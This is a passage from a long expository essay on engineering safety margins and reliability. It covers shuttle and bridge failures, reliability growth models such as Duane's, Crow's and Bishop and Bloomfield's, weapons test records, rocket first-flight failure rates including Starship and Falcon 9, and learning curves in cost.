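Feynman found the same loosening of standards in the shuttle's main engines. Originally, a part was accepted for a given running time only if two samples had each run for twice as long without failing. Then turbine blades began to crack, and the first cracks were found after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA dropped the factor of two and set the blades' limit at 1,375 seconds, although the last inspection to find no cracks had been at 1,100. Some later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds. NASA also stopped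 counting a blade as failed unless it had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman accepted that the cracks might grow slowly enough to be harmless during a flight, but he doubted that anybody knew this.

The shuttle's seals stayed the same between flights, unlike the deck at Tacoma, which Moisseiff had made thinner, but NASA became willing to accept more damage. In *Challenger*, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) attribute this to what they call fine-tuning, in which engineers and managers with partly conflicting goals keep making adjustments as they learn from experience. In their account, these adjustments lower the chance of success and continue until something breaks badly. They also argue that repeated success changes what people believe about the odds and gets them used to the risks. Before the accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a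 vehicle.

It describes NASA in 1986 convincingly, but "until something breaks" is hard to accept as a general law. An organisation that adjusted its standards for years but stopped in time would have had no disaster, so researchers would be much less likely to study it.

### Objections to the pattern

The bridges have a similar problem. Sibly and Walker had 143 accidents to choose from, and the thirty-year interval rests on five dates. Some of the cases also fit the explanation poorly. The Tay Bridge had no spans longer than engineers of the time were used to, and the president of the court of inquiry called it badly designed, badly built and badly maintained. Box girder bridges were still fairly new when two of them fell in 1970, so a generation of engineers had not had time to forget how they worked. Firth writes in *Learning from history* that the type had developed rapidly during the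 1960s.

Petroski's forecast did not do well either. He had predicted a failure in cable-stayed bridges, but then counted two footbridges that did not collapse. When a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told a reporter for Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* that the year "might still be in the range". He later excluded that collapse because it was caused by undersized steel plates and not by a new kind of behaviour. If a failure can come seven years early or late and still count, half of all years qualify, so the interval between failures is probably a coincidence.

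Although the argument about margins does not depend on the interval, it explains only a small share of failures. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* describes a study of 503 American bridge failures. The average age at failure was 52.5 years, and only eight bridges failed during construction. All the bridges in Sibly and Walker's series fell during construction or within two years of opening. These early failures are more relevant to someone judging a new design.

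A more serious objection is that engineers are often right to reduce a margin. They know more than their predecessors did, and some of the margin they inherit may be hidden surplus. Petroski mentions a view among engineers that a world without structural failures would be wasting resources on excessive caution. Cable-stayed spans more than doubled, and engineers dealt with the shaking cables by adding dampers. A list of collapses can't show how risky it is to reduce a margin, because it leaves out the reductions that turned out well.

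### Knowing why the margin was there

Whether the town should accept a thinner casing depends on why it was made thinner. The town has good grounds to accept it if the pump's manufacturer has measured how a casing of each thickness vibrates and can show that the thinner one stays still at full speed. But the town learns very little about the thinner casing if the manufacturer can say only that no casing has ever burst.

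Feynman describes the US aviation authority considering much the same test. It treated any crack in a turbine blade as a failure, but was considering a rule that would give credit for the time a crack takes to grow. Engineers would have to analyse the growth carefully with known models, stay within a known range of experience and test the materials thoroughly. The shuttle engine met none of these conditions.

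Tacoma is a harder case because Moisseiff did have a theory of how a suspension bridge carries traffic, and his light deck was sound for that purpose. For the vertical effect of wind, he had only the fact that recent bridges had stayed up. An engineer who removes something from a design therefore needs to understand every purpose it served, including any that its first designer knew about and later ones forgot.

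New York's Bronx-Whitestone Bridge has gone without a stiffening truss twice, for different reasons. It was built without one because other bridges seemed to manage without them. It had trouble with wind soon after it opened in 1939, so its owners added a truss. American Scientist's *Errors Bridge Centuries* notes that the owners replaced the truss in the 2000s with wedge-shaped panels that smooth the flow of air past the deck. They could do this because engineers by then knew what the truss did.

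The test is weakest when engineers wrongly believe that they understand the mechanism, as the designers of the Millennium Bridge did about the effect of people walking. Even then there may be warning signs. Crowds on foot had made the Auckland Harbour Bridge sway sideways in 1975 and the Golden Gate Bridge in 1987, but Petroski writes that footbridge engineers generally considered these cases anomalies.

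## Reliability growth and the models that describe it

The footbridge engineers who treated the swaying at Auckland as an anomaly missed an accidental warning. Makers of pumps, engines and weapons can get such warnings deliberately by running a prototype until it fails. Since the 1960s, statisticians have built models of reliability growth, the improvement that comes from fixing the faults these tests reveal.

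### Test, failure, diagnosis and fix

The National Research Council describes the usual cycle in US weapons programmes. Engineers run the whole system until something fails, repair it so that the test can go on, and look for the root cause. They then change the design, software, manufacturing process or maintenance instructions. They test again to see whether the failure mode has gone and whether the change has introduced a new one.

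The US Department of Defense's handbook *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) distinguishes a repair from a fix. A mechanic who replaces a leaking pump seal with an identical one has made a repair, which leaves the failure rate the same. If the manufacturer changes the seal to a harder rubber, that is a fix, and the failure rate should fall.

Managers can stop the test to make each fix or save the fixes until the test ends. The failure rate falls in many small steps if they stop each time, but stays level during the test and drops sharply afterwards if they wait. Stopping each time is usually impractical, so most programmes do some of both. Late fixes get less testing, so a bad one may go unnoticed.

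### Duane's rule and Crow's model

J. T. Duane studied the test records of fairly complex aircraft accessories, and described a regularity in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring* (1964). He divided the number of failures so far by the number of test hours so far, which gives the cumulative failure rate. When he plotted this rate against test hours, with both axes on logarithmic scales, it fell along a roughly straight line. In symbols,

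$$\frac{N(T)}{T} = kT^{-\alpha}$$

where $N(T)$ is the number of failures in the first $T$ hours, $k$ sets the general level, and the growth exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the rate falls. If $\alpha$ is zero, there is no growth. As his title suggests, Duane borrowed the idea from the learning curves that manufacturers use for costs.

The cumulative rate still counts early failures whose causes the engineers have since removed, so it makes the system look worse than it now is. The current failure rate is the slope of $N(T)$:

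$$r(T) = \frac{dN}{dT} = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{N(T)}{T}$$

Suppose the pump manufacturer runs a prototype of the larger pump, with a new electronic controller, for 1,000 hours. It stops 20 times, and the pattern of failures fits an exponent of 0.4. The cumulative mean time between failures is 1,000/20, or 50 hours. The current failure rate is (1 − 0.4) × 20/1,000, or 0.012 per hour, or one failure about every 83 hours.

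The manufacturer wants to reach 200 hours before selling the pump. Under Duane's rule the current time between failures rises with the 0.4 power of test time, so the total test time has to be

$$T = 1{,}000 \times \left(\frac{200}{83.3}\right)^{1/0.4} \approx 8{,}900 \text{ hours}$$

That means another 7,900 hours of testing, during which the prototype would fail about 54 more times.

Real failures scatter around Duane's line, and in 1974 Larry Crow gave the rule a statistical form that allows for the scatter. He treated the failures as a Poisson process, in which the numbers of failures in separate periods are independent of each other, and let the expected rate fall along Duane's curve. In the pump example, the model gives an average of about 10 failures in the next 1,000 hours, and anything from 5 to 17 would be unremarkable. If growth stopped, the average would be 12, so the test manager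 could hardly tell from those 1,000 hours whether the pump was still improving.

Crow's model is standard in US weapons programmes, although the Council points out some physically odd features. The formula gives an infinite failure rate when testing begins. It also implies that the system improves smoothly during testing, even when nobody is changing the design. A newer kind of model tracks each failure mode separately and lowers the failure rate in a step whenever engineers fix one.

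### Why growth slows

With an exponent of 0.4, each doubling of the time between failures takes 5.7 times as many total test hours, mainly because frequent faults show up first.

Suppose a prototype has only three faults, which cause a failure about once every 10, 1,000 and 100,000 hours respectively. At first it fails about every 10 hours. Engineers will probably find the most frequent fault in the first day or two, and once they remove it, the prototype runs for an average of about 990 hours between failures. Finding the next fault takes 1,000 hours on average, and finding the last takes 100,000, or more than eleven years of continuous running.

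In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM found that many faults in the company's software were so rare that each would appear only once in thousands of years of use on one machine. A small number of frequent faults, which were discovered early in the software's life, caused most of the trouble that IBM could prevent by sending out fixes in advance.

A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on a single machine will appear about twice a year across 10,000 machines. The maker will therefore hear about faults that no affordable test could have found, though most users will never encounter any given one.

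Growth may also stop. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, uses a two-phase model in which early-life failures die away and leave a constant failure rate. On a plot of the cumulative rate, the start of such a record can look much like Duane's curve, but extending that curve would predict further improvement after the failure rate has become constant.

### How much trouble N faults can cause

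Duane's and Crow's formulas need a record of past failures. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield derived a reliability limit for software using only an estimate of how many faults it contains at the start. They assume that each fault causes failures at its own constant rate, that engineers remove it the first time it causes a failure, and that removing it does not affect the other faults.

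Take a fault that causes failures at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability that it is still there after $T$ hours of use is $e^{-\lambda T}$, so its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is

$$\lambda e^{-\lambda T}$$

This is small if the fault is frequent, because somebody has almost certainly removed it by then. It is also small if the fault is very rare, because it hardly ever causes a failure. To find the worst case in between, set the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero:

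$$(1 - \lambda T)\,e^{-\lambda T} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{1}{T}$$

The worst fault to have after 1,000 hours is thus one that shows itself about once in 1,000 hours. Its expected contribution is $1/(eT)$, where $e$ is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this on average, so for $N$ faults

$$r(T) \le \frac{N}{eT}$$

If the pump's controller goes on sale with 30 faults in its software, the expected failure rate after 10,000 hours of use is at most 30/(2.718 × 10,000), or 0.0011 per hour, which means an average of at least 900 hours between failures. After 100,000 hours, which a hundred pumps would accumulate in six weeks, the average is at least 9,000 hours, provided the manufacturer sends every fix to every pump.

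The limit is usually pessimistic, since it is exact only when all the faults have the worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the fault rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the limit is about four times too high. In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they derive a less pessimistic limit from evidence that the rates of software faults follow a lognormal distribution.

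By Duane's curve, the pump prototype would still be failing at a rate of 0.005 per hour after 8,900 hours. The limit implies that if every fix works, the prototype could fail at that rate so late only if it started with more than 120 faults. If the engineers are sure that it had far fewer, slow growth along the curve would be a sign that some of their fixes are not working.

Bishop and Bloomfield compared their limit with several sets of records. One came from an experiment with three versions of a program, which had 31 faults between them. Most of the times between failures were longer than the minimum set by the limit, and a faulty fix caused the one that fell far short. In the records of a telephone exchange, the time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the minimum. It dropped again after long use, apparently because new exchanges with different settings or traffic were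 coming into service.

These comparisons support the reasoning more than its use in advance. In the experiment, the researchers already knew the number of faults, and for the exchange they assumed it was one and a half times the number already found. The manufacturer of a new controller has to estimate $N$ another way, for instance from the length of the program. If the true number is twice the estimate, the time between failures could be half as long as promised.

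### Fixes that only partly work

A fix rarely removes a failure mode completely. In earlier programmes cited in a Department of Defense handbook, fixes cut the failure rate of the modes they addressed by 70% on average, with programme averages ranging from 55% to 85%. Software fixes may do better, according to the handbook. Managers also leave some failure modes unfixed, such as those in ready-made commercial parts.

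These two facts put a ceiling on growth. Let $M_0$ be the mean time between failures at the start, $s$ the share of the initial failure rate that the engineers try to fix, and $d$ the average effectiveness of their fixes. Even if they find every fault they are willing to fix, the time between failures cannot exceed

$$M_{\max} = \frac{M_0}{1 - sd}$$

If the engineers tackle 95% of the initial failure rate and their fixes are 70% effective, the ceiling on the mean time between failures is three times the starting value. In the pump example, the fitted curve gives about 10 failures in the first 300 hours, or one every 31 hours, so the ceiling is about 92 hours. The manufacturer's target of 200 hours would then be out of reach however long the test ran, although Duane's formula predicts that 8,900 hours of testing would be enough. To reach the target, the engineers would need a better initial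 design or fixes that are 89% effective, which is higher than any programme average in the Department's range.

A fix can also introduce a new fault, which may in principle be worse than the old one. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that this matters little in the long run, because the new fault is subject to the same limit, counted from the day of the fix. This is more reassuring to people who will use the software for decades with few further changes than to a buyer who takes delivery the week after a large batch of fixes.

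Adams thought that once a program had been used for hundreds of months in total across all its users, a typical customer should generally stop installing fixes in advance and wait until a fault caused trouble. Most of the remaining faults would never affect that customer, and each fix carried some risk.

### Tests that differ from use

The models generally assume that only the fixes change between one test and the next. In the Council's example of a case where this is false, engineers test a system in the cold, fix the failure modes they find, and then test it in the heat. The measured failure rate may rise, even though the system now has fewer faults. The Council says one could argue for a separate growth curve for each environment, though it calls this "somewhat extreme".

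Gentle tests cause the opposite error, since a system on a laboratory bench often runs much longer between failures than it will in the field. Planners sometimes make an allowance for this. In one planning curve that the Council reproduces, the system must average 90 hours between failures by the end of development testing. The planners subtract a tenth for failure modes that will appear only in realistic use, which leaves 81 hours, still above the required 65. But the size of such an allowance is a guess, because nobody has yet seen the failure modes it is meant to cover.

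The manufacturer's pump has the same problem if the factory tests it on clean water. After 8,900 hours the engineers may have fixed nearly everything that fails in clean water and still know very little about the failures that grit causes. Bishop and Bloomfield reach a similar result for software. When people begin to use a program in a new way, the faults that only this use can trigger have not been tested, so $T$ starts from zero for them.

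### The record of US weapons programmes

From 2006 to 2011, the Pentagon's test office reported to Congress on 52 evaluations of major systems. Half of the systems missed their reliability thresholds. The office judged 30% of the 52 unsuitable for service, a judgment that also considers factors such as maintenance and training. All 52 went into full-rate production, according to the National Research Council.

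Earlier figures suggest a decline during the 1990s. The Pentagon estimated that 41% of operational tests of its largest programmes met their reliability requirements between 1985 and 1990, but 20% did between 1996 and 2000. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, told the Council's panel that the problem had become very serious in the mid-1990s, when reforms abolished sets of military standards and cut engineering staff.

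The Council's panel attributed the shortfalls mainly to designs that were unreliable from the start. Too often, a system failed more times in its first development test than its planners had expected in the whole programme. A shortfall does not always mean that the engineers did badly, though, because the panel also knew of several requirements that were technically infeasible.

Low initial reliability is hard to make up. In the Department's historical figures, the initial time between failures averaged 30% of the goal for the mature system, and the lowest figure was 15%. A programme that starts at 5% of its goal needs a twentyfold improvement, but the largest in those records was less than sevenfold. The delay may also cost buyers money. The Air Force put other requirements ahead of reliability on the F-22A fighter, and after seven years of production it had to budget an extra $400 million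 to address quality problems and reach the aircraft's baseline reliability.

### One system's curve and the next system's

Engineers use growth models to estimate a system's current reliability, forecast its future reliability, and plan tests for systems not yet built. The evidence is much better for estimates of current reliability than for forecasts, as the pump example shows. In the table, only the growth exponent changes, and the failure count stays at 20 in 1,000 hours. The lowest and highest exponents are the ends of the range the Department of Defense gives for past systems measured by time or distance, and 0.32 is the median.

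| Growth exponent | Current time between failures | Total test time to reach 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 65 hours | 133,000 hours |
| 0.32 | 74 hours | 22,800 hours |
| 0.40 | 83 hours | 8,900 hours |
| 0.50 | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
| 0.53 | 106 hours | 3,300 hours |

The choice of exponent changes the estimate of current reliability by a factor of 1.6 and the forecast by a factor of 40. The test does not show which row is right. With only 20 failures, the standard error of the exponent is about 0.13, so a fitted value of 0.4 is consistent with a true value of 0.27 or 0.53. After 1,000 hours of testing, the manufacturer knows little more about the exponent, for extrapolation, than it could have learned from the historical range beforehand.

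The Council's panel takes a similar view of forecasts, but for different reasons. Time on test is often a poor guide to how much reliability has improved, and the models leave out test conditions. The panel accepts growth models for tracking a system's present reliability if somebody has checked their assumptions, but suspects that in many cases they are curve fitting that does no better than ordinary regression. It opposes using them to forecast without thorough validation, which it expects would regularly show that they cannot predict reliability "past the very near future".

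The panel's recommendations make an exception for planning at the start of development, when there are no test data. Forecasts are surely weakest at that stage, but a planner needs some estimate of how many test hours to pay for. Testing can still reveal a mistake in that estimate, whereas a forecast that replaces the remaining tests does not get this check.

An unbuilt system has no failure data, so its exponent has to come from another source. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference*, a guide from a maker of reliability software, says that no underlying theory lets engineers estimate the parameters of Duane's model in advance. Duane suggested using 0.5 for everything, which the Department now calls unrealistic. Missiles and other systems that are used only once have had a median exponent of 0.47, compared with 0.32 for systems whose use is measured in time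 or distance.

The Council recommends taking the exponent from similar systems, ideally ones that share some nearly identical components and have been through both development and operational testing. The starting reliability needs a separate estimate, which engineers can build from records of parts used before and analysis of how the new parts might fail. The panel could not find out whether programmes commonly choose exponents this way.

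The pump manufacturer has a suitable predecessor, whose log shows a fivefold improvement. At an exponent of 0.4, a fivefold improvement takes about 56 times the initial running time, so the manufacturer can roughly estimate how much testing to book for the larger model. The Council would also have it keep some money in reserve in case growth is slower. But the old pump improved because engineers found and fixed particular faults in its seal and bearing. If the larger pump keeps those parts and their duty, it should benefit from those fixes from the start. Its new controller will have its own faults, and the old log doesn't show how many there are or how often they will stop the pump.

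## Failures of rockets in their first flights

The pump manufacturer could roughly estimate its new controller's early faults from how other firms' new controllers did in their first months, but few firms publish such figures. Rocket launches into space are expensive and conspicuous, and outsiders usually learn whether they worked. Their results form one of the longest public records of how new designs perform in real conditions.

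### The record from 1957 to 1999

Benjamin and colleagues tabulated the launches of 19 rocket families that entered service between 1957 and 1998. They counted a launch as a failure if it did not reach orbit, and left out partial failures. Fifteen of the families had flown at least five times by 1999. The first five launches of each, 75 in total, included 21 failures (28%). Over all 3,665 launches of the 19 families, 251 failed (about 7%).

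Long-lived rockets did become more reliable. The eight families that flew more than 100 times each lost 13 of their combined first 40 launches, about a third, but less than 7% of all their launches. These families are a useful check because the two rates above could differ even if no rocket improved. If makers quickly abandon bad rockets, the good ones supply most of the later launches and pull the overall rate down.

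The rockets took a while to become more reliable. Of the 15 families, four failed on their first launch (27%), and 17 of the next 60 launches, four per family, also failed (28%). Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the chance of losing a rocket typically halves after about 40 flights. They found a similar pace in each programme they examined, which they attribute to a shared policy of removing each cause of failure as soon as it appears.

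In the table, rocket families that first flew in 1975 or later lost 8 of their first 30 launches (27%), and older families lost 13 of 45 (29%). An article in The Space Review objects to judging modern rockets by the earliest launches, when essentially nobody knew how to build a successful one. The objection is reasonable, but these similar rates give it little support. They may hide an improvement among established makers, because some of the later families came from countries with little launch experience, such as India.

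### What counts as new, and what counts as a failure

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, found that a developer's experience matters a great deal, and its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) gives separate figures for the early launches of new and experienced developers. Seradata's *maiden flights are becoming more reliable* covers only new rockets and gives a first-flight loss rate of 50% since 1990 but 30% since 2000. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) examines the first two flights of US rockets whose developers already had at least five successes.

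| Launches counted | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First five launches of 15 families, 1957–1999 (Benjamin and colleagues) | 21 of 75 | 28% |
| Early launches by newcomers, 1980–2002 (FAA) | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| Early launches by experienced developers, 1980–2002 (FAA) | 5 of 18 | 28% |
| First launches of brand-new rockets since 2000 (Seradata) | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| First two launches of new or modified US rockets, 1980–2017 (Cross and Vesely) | 15 of 151 | 10% |

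Cross and Vesely's rate, 10%, is the lowest, largely because they call a rocket new if it has a new engine, a different upper stage or a different set of boosters. Their list includes nearly 30 versions of Delta, and a modified Delta keeps most of the old design. Their rate is a good guide when an experienced maker modifies a rocket. For a brand-new rocket, 30% is a better guess, though a rough one, because three failures in ten launches are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 60%.

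The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) reports launch vehicle errors in 52 of 795 US launches from 1980 to 2015. In 31 of them the payload never reached orbit, in 13 it reached the wrong orbit, and in eight it reached the right orbit but was damaged or took an unplanned route. The failure rate is 3.9% if only the 31 count and 6.5% if all 52 do. The eight include the last flight of the shuttle Columbia, which reached its planned orbit with a damaged wing.

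The FAA is concerned mainly with the safety of people on the ground, so it counts a flight as a failure whenever the rocket fails to complete a phase of normal flight. This includes failures after the rocket reaches orbit, because the same stage might fail earlier in another flight. The definition applies only once the rocket has moved off the pad, so it excludes the Falcon 9 that exploded on its pad in 2016, even though the explosion destroyed the customer's satellite.

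### Atlas and Delta

The engineers who designed Atlas from scratch worked under time pressure in the early Cold War, and Atlas had ten failures in its first 19 flights. Thor, the rocket from which Delta descends, started about as badly, with five failures in ten launches in its first year. After engineers had replaced Thor's unreliable components, Delta lost one of its first five launches, while Atlas lost three. By 1999 Delta had lost 5% of its launches and Atlas 13%. (One sentence in Benjamin and colleagues' paper calls Atlas the more reliable at first, but their data show the reverse.)

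Delta's only early failure was its first launch, whereas the first Atlas launch in the table succeeded. A comparison after one launch each would therefore have wrongly favored Atlas.

Benjamin and colleagues think Thor's early failures had already exposed most of the faults that Delta might otherwise have carried. Delta may also have had fewer faults because it first flew two years after Atlas, when rocket engineers in general knew more, and because its makers had set out to build a more reliable rocket than Thor. Benjamin and colleagues also think extensive testing before the first flight can make up for a lack of heritage.

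Mattenberger, Leszczynski and colleagues (2012), in *Launch vehicle reliability growth*, argue that the heritage and maturity of a rocket's main elements matter more to its early flights than the calculated reliability of its components. They also point out that many rockets fly so rarely that they may retire before they mature. Suppose a buyer has ten satellites to launch, one on each flight, and can choose between two new rockets. The first will eventually fail once in 100 flights but will average one failure in five over its first ten. The second will eventually fail once in 50 flights but will average one failure in ten at first. The buyer should expect to lose two satellites on the first rocket and one on the second, so the second is the better choice despite its higher long-term failure rate.

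### How a design change undoes some of the growth

Even a long record can be misleading if engineers kept changing the rocket. Centaur is an American upper stage that has flown on several rockets since the 1960s. In *Reliability growth and the caveats of averaging*, Morse, Putney and Fragola compared its average failure rate with the rates at different points in its history. The average understated the risk of the first launches by a factor of almost 10 and overstated that of the last launches by a factor of more than 3. If the average were 6%, the first launches would have failed nearly 60% of the time and the last ones less than 2%.

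Centaur's reliability did not improve steadily, however. Several of its failures came from design changes meant to improve the stage or adapt it to a new rocket. Each configuration had its own growth curve, and the curve for the whole family is an average of them.

A simple example shows why changing a rocket brings back only part of its early risk. Suppose a new rocket has two stages, each with a 10% chance of failure, so about 19% of flights fail. After many flights and fixes, each stage fails 1% of the time and the rocket about 2%. The engineers then replace the upper stage with a larger one. If the new stage starts out as unreliable as the old one did, it fails 10% of the time, the lower stage still fails 1% of the time, and about 11% of flights fail. This is lower than the original 19% but more than five times the rate just before the change. If the heavier upper stage also puts new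 loads on the lower one, some of the lower stage's gains in reliability may be lost too.

Go and colleagues saw no sign of reliability growth in US launches as a whole, where errors in design, manufacturing, assembly and software occurred at a fairly constant rate from 1980 to 2015. They suspect that manufacturers updated their rockets so often that the later ones were in effect different systems.

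### An estimate built from parts

Cross and Vesely wanted an estimate of first-flight risk that depends on the rocket's design. They objected that a probabilistic risk assessment typically describes a mature rocket, after flights have exposed most of its design and installation errors. They sorted the 15 early failures in their data by the type of part that failed, then divided the number of failures of each type by the number of those parts flown. They applied these failure rates to a hypothetical new rocket by counting its parts of each type.

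In the last column, Cross and Vesely give credit for heritage by treating the solid motors, the upper-stage engines and some of the steering units as if each had already flown five times, because earlier rockets used them.

| Part | Early failures | Number on new rocket | Chance of failure | With heritage credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics and software | 2 in 151 | 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| First-stage liquid engines | 2 in 203 | 3 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
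| Solid motors | 1 in 161 | 2 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Upper-stage engines | 3 in 148 | 2 | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Stage separation | 3 in 220 | 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Release of the nose cover | 3 in 149 | 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Engine steering | 1 in 512 | 7 | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| **Whole rocket** | | | **13.4%** | **9.0%** |

The bottom line is the chance that at least one part fails, if the parts fail independently:

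$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of failure in row $i$. Heritage cuts the estimate by a third, from about 1 in 7.5 to 1 in 11.

The method requires an engineer to state which parts are new and which have a track record, but each row is based on three failures at most. With one fewer failure among the upper-stage engines, the figure in that row would fall by a third. Cross and Vesely themselves warn that a rocket with new technology may fail in ways that no earlier rocket has.

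The size of the heritage credit is also open to doubt. In Cross and Vesely's table for a whole rocket, the estimated chance of failure is 13.4% before the first flight, 7.0% after one success and 1.3% after ten, closely following the formula $0.147/(n+1.1)$, where $n$ is the number of successful flights. If one success really nearly halved the chance of failure, second flights should have failed about half as often as first flights, since most of them followed a success. But Cross and Vesely combined first and second flights because their failure rates looked similar, and the older record shows no improvement over the first five launches either. The credit may still be fair for the upper-stage engine in their example, which has flown successfully many times on other rockets. It is harder to defend for a part whose only evidence is a good test programme. Cross and Vesely would allow up to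 ten flights' credit for a programme that finds and corrects every hidden defect before launch, but nobody can know in advance that a programme has done so.

### The regulator's numbers

The FAA needs a failure probability to work out the danger to people under a rocket's path. In October 2000 it proposed fixed values of 0.31 for each of a rocket's first 15 flights and 0.10 for each of the next 15. After those 30 flights, the operator would use the rocket's own record.

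In its 2005 guide, the FAA called this method "rigid" and offered a more flexible one. For a rocket's first two flights, the analyst takes the record of rockets that similar developers built in similar circumstances, and uses the upper end of a 60% confidence interval for the probability of failure. With the FAA's figures, this gives about 0.86 for a new developer and 0.40 for an experienced one, before any adjustment for the particular case. From the third flight, the estimate depends on the rocket's own results. It is 0.28 after two successes and no failures, and 0.07 after ten successes and no failures.

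Cross and Vesely's table gives 0.048 and 0.013 at the same points. Much of the gap arises because the FAA makes its estimates to protect the public, so they err on the side of caution. But the gap also shows that, after a short run of successes, an estimate still depends heavily on what the analyst assumed beforehand.

The federal regulation *Probability of failure analysis*, as it stood in April 2025, requires that the estimate for a rocket with fewer than two flights take account of all previous launches of vehicles developed and launched in similar circumstances. It sets no fixed values and does not specify how similar the circumstances must be. The FAA's two groups of developers show that the choice of comparable vehicles can double the estimate.

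### Starship and other recent rockets

Starship is a two-stage rocket that SpaceX has been testing since 2023. Its booster and upper stage, called the ship, are both meant to be reused. SpaceX has flown three versions of the rocket.

| Version | Flights | Period | Failures by the usual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | April 2023 – November 2024 | 2 (its first two flights) |
| 2 | 5 | January – October 2025 | 3 (its first three flights) |
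| 3 | 4 | May – November 2026 | 0 |

The second version of Starship seems to have lost the reliability gained with the first. SpaceX had four successes in a row, changed the ship's structure and electronics, among other things, and then had three failures in a row. On the first failed flight, propellant leaked faster than the ship's systems could handle. Version 3 did better on the way up, but on its first two flights the booster hit the sea at high speed.

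The usual count of Starship's successes and failures is hard to apply consistently. The third flight counts as a success, although the ship rolled out of control after reaching its planned path and was lost on re-entry. The ninth counts as a failure. The ship again lost control after reaching its planned engine cut-off, but this time it had also failed to release its dummy satellites. If a flight counts as a failure whenever either stage comes down out of control, eight of the first 14 failed. SpaceX itself called the first flight a success because its main aim had been to clear the launch pad.

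A company testing a rocket may also accept risks that it would not take with a customer's satellite. SpaceX removed heat-shield tiles from Starship's upper stage on several flights to see what would happen. Starship did not carry a working payload to orbit until September 2026, when it released 26 communications satellites. On the next flight, in November, it released 26 more, and the launch tower caught a returning upper stage for the first time. PBS News' *SpaceX's Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026) reports that the booster exploded shortly after lift-off. Whether that flight counts as a success depends on whether the criteria include recovering the booster for reuse.

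By the usual count, five of Starship's 15 flights failed, a rate of 0.33, which happens to be close to the 0.31 that the FAA proposed in 2000. In 2025, three companies that had never reached orbit flew new rockets for the first time. Blue Origin's New Glenn reached orbit in January, but the company lost the booster it had hoped to land. Isar Aerospace's Spectrum fell into the sea off Norway within a minute of its launch in March, and Gilmour Space's Eris came down in Australia after about 14 seconds in July.

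A design change need not cause failures. SpaceX's older rocket, Falcon 9, has been through several major redesigns, and none of them failed on its first flight. Its only failure in its first 19 flights was the 2015 loss that investigators traced to a strut. In *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, Everett and Dezfuli (2016) used those 19 flights to forecast the rocket's later reliability. On the flight data alone, Falcon 9 seemed to be getting slightly less reliable, because the one failure came on the last of those flights. Everett and Dezfuli combined the data with an assumption that rockets usually improve, based partly on how the reliability of the Shuttle, Atlas V and Delta IV had grown. They put the chance of success at 93.8% for the next flight and 95% for the 40th. They calculated that, even with no more failures, their estimate would not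 reach 99.3% until flight 129.

Falcon 9 passed flight 129 without another failure in flight. By late November 2026, its family had flown about 700 times since the forecast's last data point, with only one failure, in July 2024. This count excludes the explosion on the pad in 2016, a month before Everett and Dezfuli presented their paper. They had correctly predicted from the reliability growth of other rockets that Falcon 9 would improve, but they greatly underestimated how much.

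## Cost records as evidence about failure

It took years of flights to show how reliable Falcon 9 was. Cost figures are available much sooner, since a manufacturer has an estimate before fabrication begins and bills from then on. If costs indicate future failures, a buyer can use them at the design stage.

People use cost records as evidence about failure in three ways. They take a falling unit cost to mean that a factory is repeating one design, and a cost overrun to mean that a design is newer than its makers thought. They also worry when a budget looks too small for a complicated design.

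### Wright's learning curve

The American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described the learning curve in *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936). He found that the labour needed per aircraft fell by about 20% each time the number built doubled. If $C_1$ is the cost of the first unit and $r$ the saving per doubling, the $n$th unit costs

$$C_n = C_1\, n^{-b}, \qquad b = -\log_2(1-r)$$

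Suppose the first of the old pumps cost 90,000 euros and the saving is 20%. The second costs 72,000, the fourth 57,600 and the eighth 46,080, which is 51% of the first, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.512. To cut the cost by the same proportion again, the factory has to reach its 64th pump. (Wright worked with the average for all the aircraft built so far. Many later users apply the formula to each new unit, as here.)

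Duane modelled his formula for reliability growth on such curves, and it has the same form, with test hours in place of units and failures per hour in place of cost. The median growth exponent in the Department of Defense's records, 0.32, also gives the same 20% fall per doubling, though that is surely a coincidence.

Unit cost falls as workers get practice at making the same design, while reliability grows when engineers change the design. If a manufacturer builds 64 pumps from the same drawings, the last may cost about a quarter as much as the first and still have all its design faults. But engineers can make a single prototype far more reliable on a test bench before anyone builds a second. Their fixes may well raise the cost of the next pump, since a harder seal costs more and workers have to learn how to fit it.

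A steadily falling unit cost is therefore mainly evidence that the maker kept building the same pump, unless the savings came from a design change such as a thinner casing. Repeating a design is still useful to a buyer, because the service record of the earlier pumps then applies to the later ones. A sudden jump in unit cost may mean that the pump was redesigned, and redesigns brought back some of Centaur's early failures.

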